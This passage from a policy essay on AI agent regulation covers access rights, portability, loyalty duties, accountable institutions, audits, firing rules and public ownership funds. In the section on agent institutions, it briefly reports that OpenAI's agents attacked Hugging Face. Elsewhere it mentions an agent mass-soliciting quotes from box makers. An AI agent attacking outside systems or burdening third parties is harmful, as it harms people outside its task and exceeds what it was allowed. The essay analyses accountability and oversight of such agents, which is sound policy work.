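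In the United States, Senator Mark Warner published a draft AI AGENT Act on 29 June. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes the draft as requiring platforms with at least 50 million American customers to admit agents their users had authorised, on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Amazon, for example, would have to let a customer use her own agent, and if she used Alexa instead, Alexa would have to act in her interests. Goodman notes that much of what the plan needs doesn't exist yet, including a reliable way for agents to determine a user's interests.

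The draft builds on the rule that lets people keep their telephone number when they switch phone companies. A number is short and works the same everywhere, but an agent's information about its user may be scattered across years of messages. In *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, FitzGerald wants users to have the right to export their agent's memories, chats and files in a standard format. OpenClaw is an agent that runs on models from different companies, so users can, at least technically, change the model and keep the agent.

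In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar doubt that open standards and market rules would be enough. They also want the public to have access to computing power and capable models that the platforms don't own. Otherwise users could choose between many agents that all depend on the same few companies. The French competition authority's opinion of July 2026 gives some support to this worry. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together have more than 84% of users, according to Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google*. Agents are cheap to launch, but they have trouble reaching people whose phone or office software already includes one.

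The Autorité de la concurrence thought it was too early to predict how the market would develop, and mainly recommended enforcing existing rules and encouraging open standards. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, argues against detailed rules for large platforms because they are rigid, while ordinary competition law can adapt to new kinds of business. But competition cases are slow, as ICLE admits, and a market that has settled on one or two agents may be hard to reopen.

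*Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* distinguishes the immediate danger that platforms shut out independent agents from the later danger that successful agents become gatekeepers themselves and steer what people buy. Requiring Amazon to admit Meta's Muse would deal with the first danger but could bring the second closer, because Meta is already a large company.

A duty of loyalty is meant to stop agents from putting their provider's interests ahead of the user's. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) recommends one for consumer agents, especially in areas such as finance and health, and notes that companies currently don't have to disclose their conflicts of interest. Suppose a £30 kettle and a £32 one suit a user equally well, and the seller of the more expensive one pays the agent's provider £3 per sale. A loyal agent buys the cheaper kettle. An auditor could check this by running the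 same request many times with and without the commission.

The duty of loyalty might end some agents that are free to use, if commissions fund them. It also does nothing for third parties such as the box makers. The mixer firm's agent was loyal to the firm when it asked twelve of them for quotes, and a more loyal agent might have sent requests to twenty.

### Rules for institutions that agents take part in

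People who behave badly in an institution can lose their job or reputation, but an agent's owner can copy, replace or rename it. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) therefore proposes that a known person or organisation answer for every agent, with a record of what the agent did and which model it used. Honest deployers could do this at little expense. The record would help the box maker find out whom to sue, and a court could block one abusive sender without blocking everybody.

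The usual proposals go further, adding registers and licences for agents. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) object that these proposals mostly add software to control other software, which leaves even less room for human decisions. They want people to lead the audits and someone to write down each agent's goals so that responsibility can be traced to a person.

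Törnberg's main example is a scientific journal in which agents write and review the papers. To stop them from submitting more than anyone can check, he suggests that they earn credits by reviewing and spend them to submit. If each paper needs three reviews, a laboratory whose agents submit 100 papers must supply 300 reviews. Like the deposit above, this puts the burden on the people who create the work, but it requires no money.

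The credits may not lead to much scrutiny, though, because an agent can write 300 shallow reviews about as easily as it wrote the papers. Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews, but the second reviewers could be just as careless. Credits could also keep out newcomers or encourage laboratories to approve each other's work.

Similar models also tend to make the same mistakes. If three independent reviewers each miss a flaw 20% of the time, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If they are copies of one model, all three could miss it up to 20% of the time. Törnberg would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and record each review before the reviewers see the others. The benefits office in the earlier example broke this rule when it let an agent from the same provider decide appeals.

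He also wants editors' decisions to be open to independent appeal, and humans to decide the institution's purpose and which risks it may take. His own journal for agents, MoltJournal, applies five of his seven principles, but there are no results yet to judge them by. He proposes experiments in which matched groups of agents work under different rules, partly because methods that work on people may fail on agents. OpenAI's agents, for example, developed their own habits and division of labour on their message board before they attacked Hugging Face.

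Outside audits, the approach taken in Illinois's SB 315, give the public a check that doesn't rely on a company's word. Their value depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's review, and OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigation to one week. An auditor who can't choose which records to open may certify only the parts of the company that had no problems.

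In September 2026 California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Employers pay for the reviewer's time, and workers get a person who can notice when the software has confused them with somebody else. But a manager with two hours to review 40 recommendations has three minutes for each, so she may approve nearly all of them, like the purchasing manager.

A European case suggests how courts could look past a manager's approval of the software's advice. EU law restricts decisions based only on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. An employment court reviewing a firing could similarly ask how often managers reject the software's advice and how long they spend on it. A rule about firing would not help young people whom employers never hired.

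### A share in the machines

An essay in The New Republic argues that displaced workers should own part of the capital that replaced them, rather than receive retraining and cash payments, which it says treat lost jobs as a misfortune. It says these workers will find it hard to demand ownership, because they are scattered and their professions stop recruiting before anyone can organise. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed moving 50% of the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund that would pay every American a dividend. The essay supports this proposal but argues that workers should be owners in a fuller sense.

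A share of the gains from agents may not make up for workers' lost wages. Suppose a firm paid a buyer £30,000 a year and an agent now does her work for £4,000. The firm gains £26,000, and even half of that would give her only £13,000, less than half her old wage. If competition forces the firm to lower its prices, its customers get the gain and there is no extra profit to share. A national fund spreads the risk over many companies, but it pays a displaced buyer no more than someone whose job is safe.

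Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, so such a scheme can last. But receiving a dividend doesn't give residents control of the fund, and in several years politicians have cut the payment below the amount set by the traditional formula. If a fund held half of an AI company's votes, whoever appointed the fund's managers could influence what the company's model refuses to do. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, some people would welcome that influence and others would see it as the greater danger. Non-voting shares would avoid this problem, but they would give workers income without control.

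### When one good rule undermines another

Strict identification can help a platform exclude its competitors' agents. Amazon asks how it can know that a bot is acting on a real customer's wishes, according to Mint's *Amazon doesn’t want Meta’s AI agent to shop on its site*. Amazon could use a label to check this, but also to identify which agents belong to Meta. Outside retail, Delta has stopped agents from booking flights, and JPMorgan Chase's chief executive says the bank will block outside agents from customers' accounts, according to The Journal's *Could an AI agent work for you*. Banks have better reasons than most companies to be careful, but blocking outside agents could also protect sales of their own products.

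One solution would be to treat the label like a car's number plate. The shop could check that a customer had authorised the agent and that someone would answer for any damage, while an independent register would hold the provider's name and disclose it only if something went wrong. Some providers have worse security than others, so the shop could also ask for a certificate, provided that its own agent needed one too and that a rival could get one from somebody other than the shop. Warner's draft similarly pairs authorisation with a right of access.

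Heavy liability can favour large firms in a similar way. If compulsory insurance cost every provider £100,000 a year, a provider with a million users would pay 10p per user, and one with 2,000 users would pay £50 per user. Exempting small providers would protect competition but leave the people their agents harm to bear some of the losses, because a company with £1 million can't pay for £10 million of damage. Premiums based on how many people use an agent and what it has permission to do would be fairer than a flat charge.

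The EU directive exempts free software that people develop outside any business, so someone harmed by a volunteer-built agent may have to claim from the individual who ran it, who may have little money and no insurance. But making the volunteers liable would probably end their projects and leave users with the agents of a few large companies.

Shared ownership could weaken all the other rules. If a country pays its citizens from AI companies' profits, they have a reason to vote against anything that lowers those profits, including taxes on data centres and compensation for people they don't know. A citizen who receives $1,000 a year this way may care more about next year's payment than about compensating a maintainer for lost free time.
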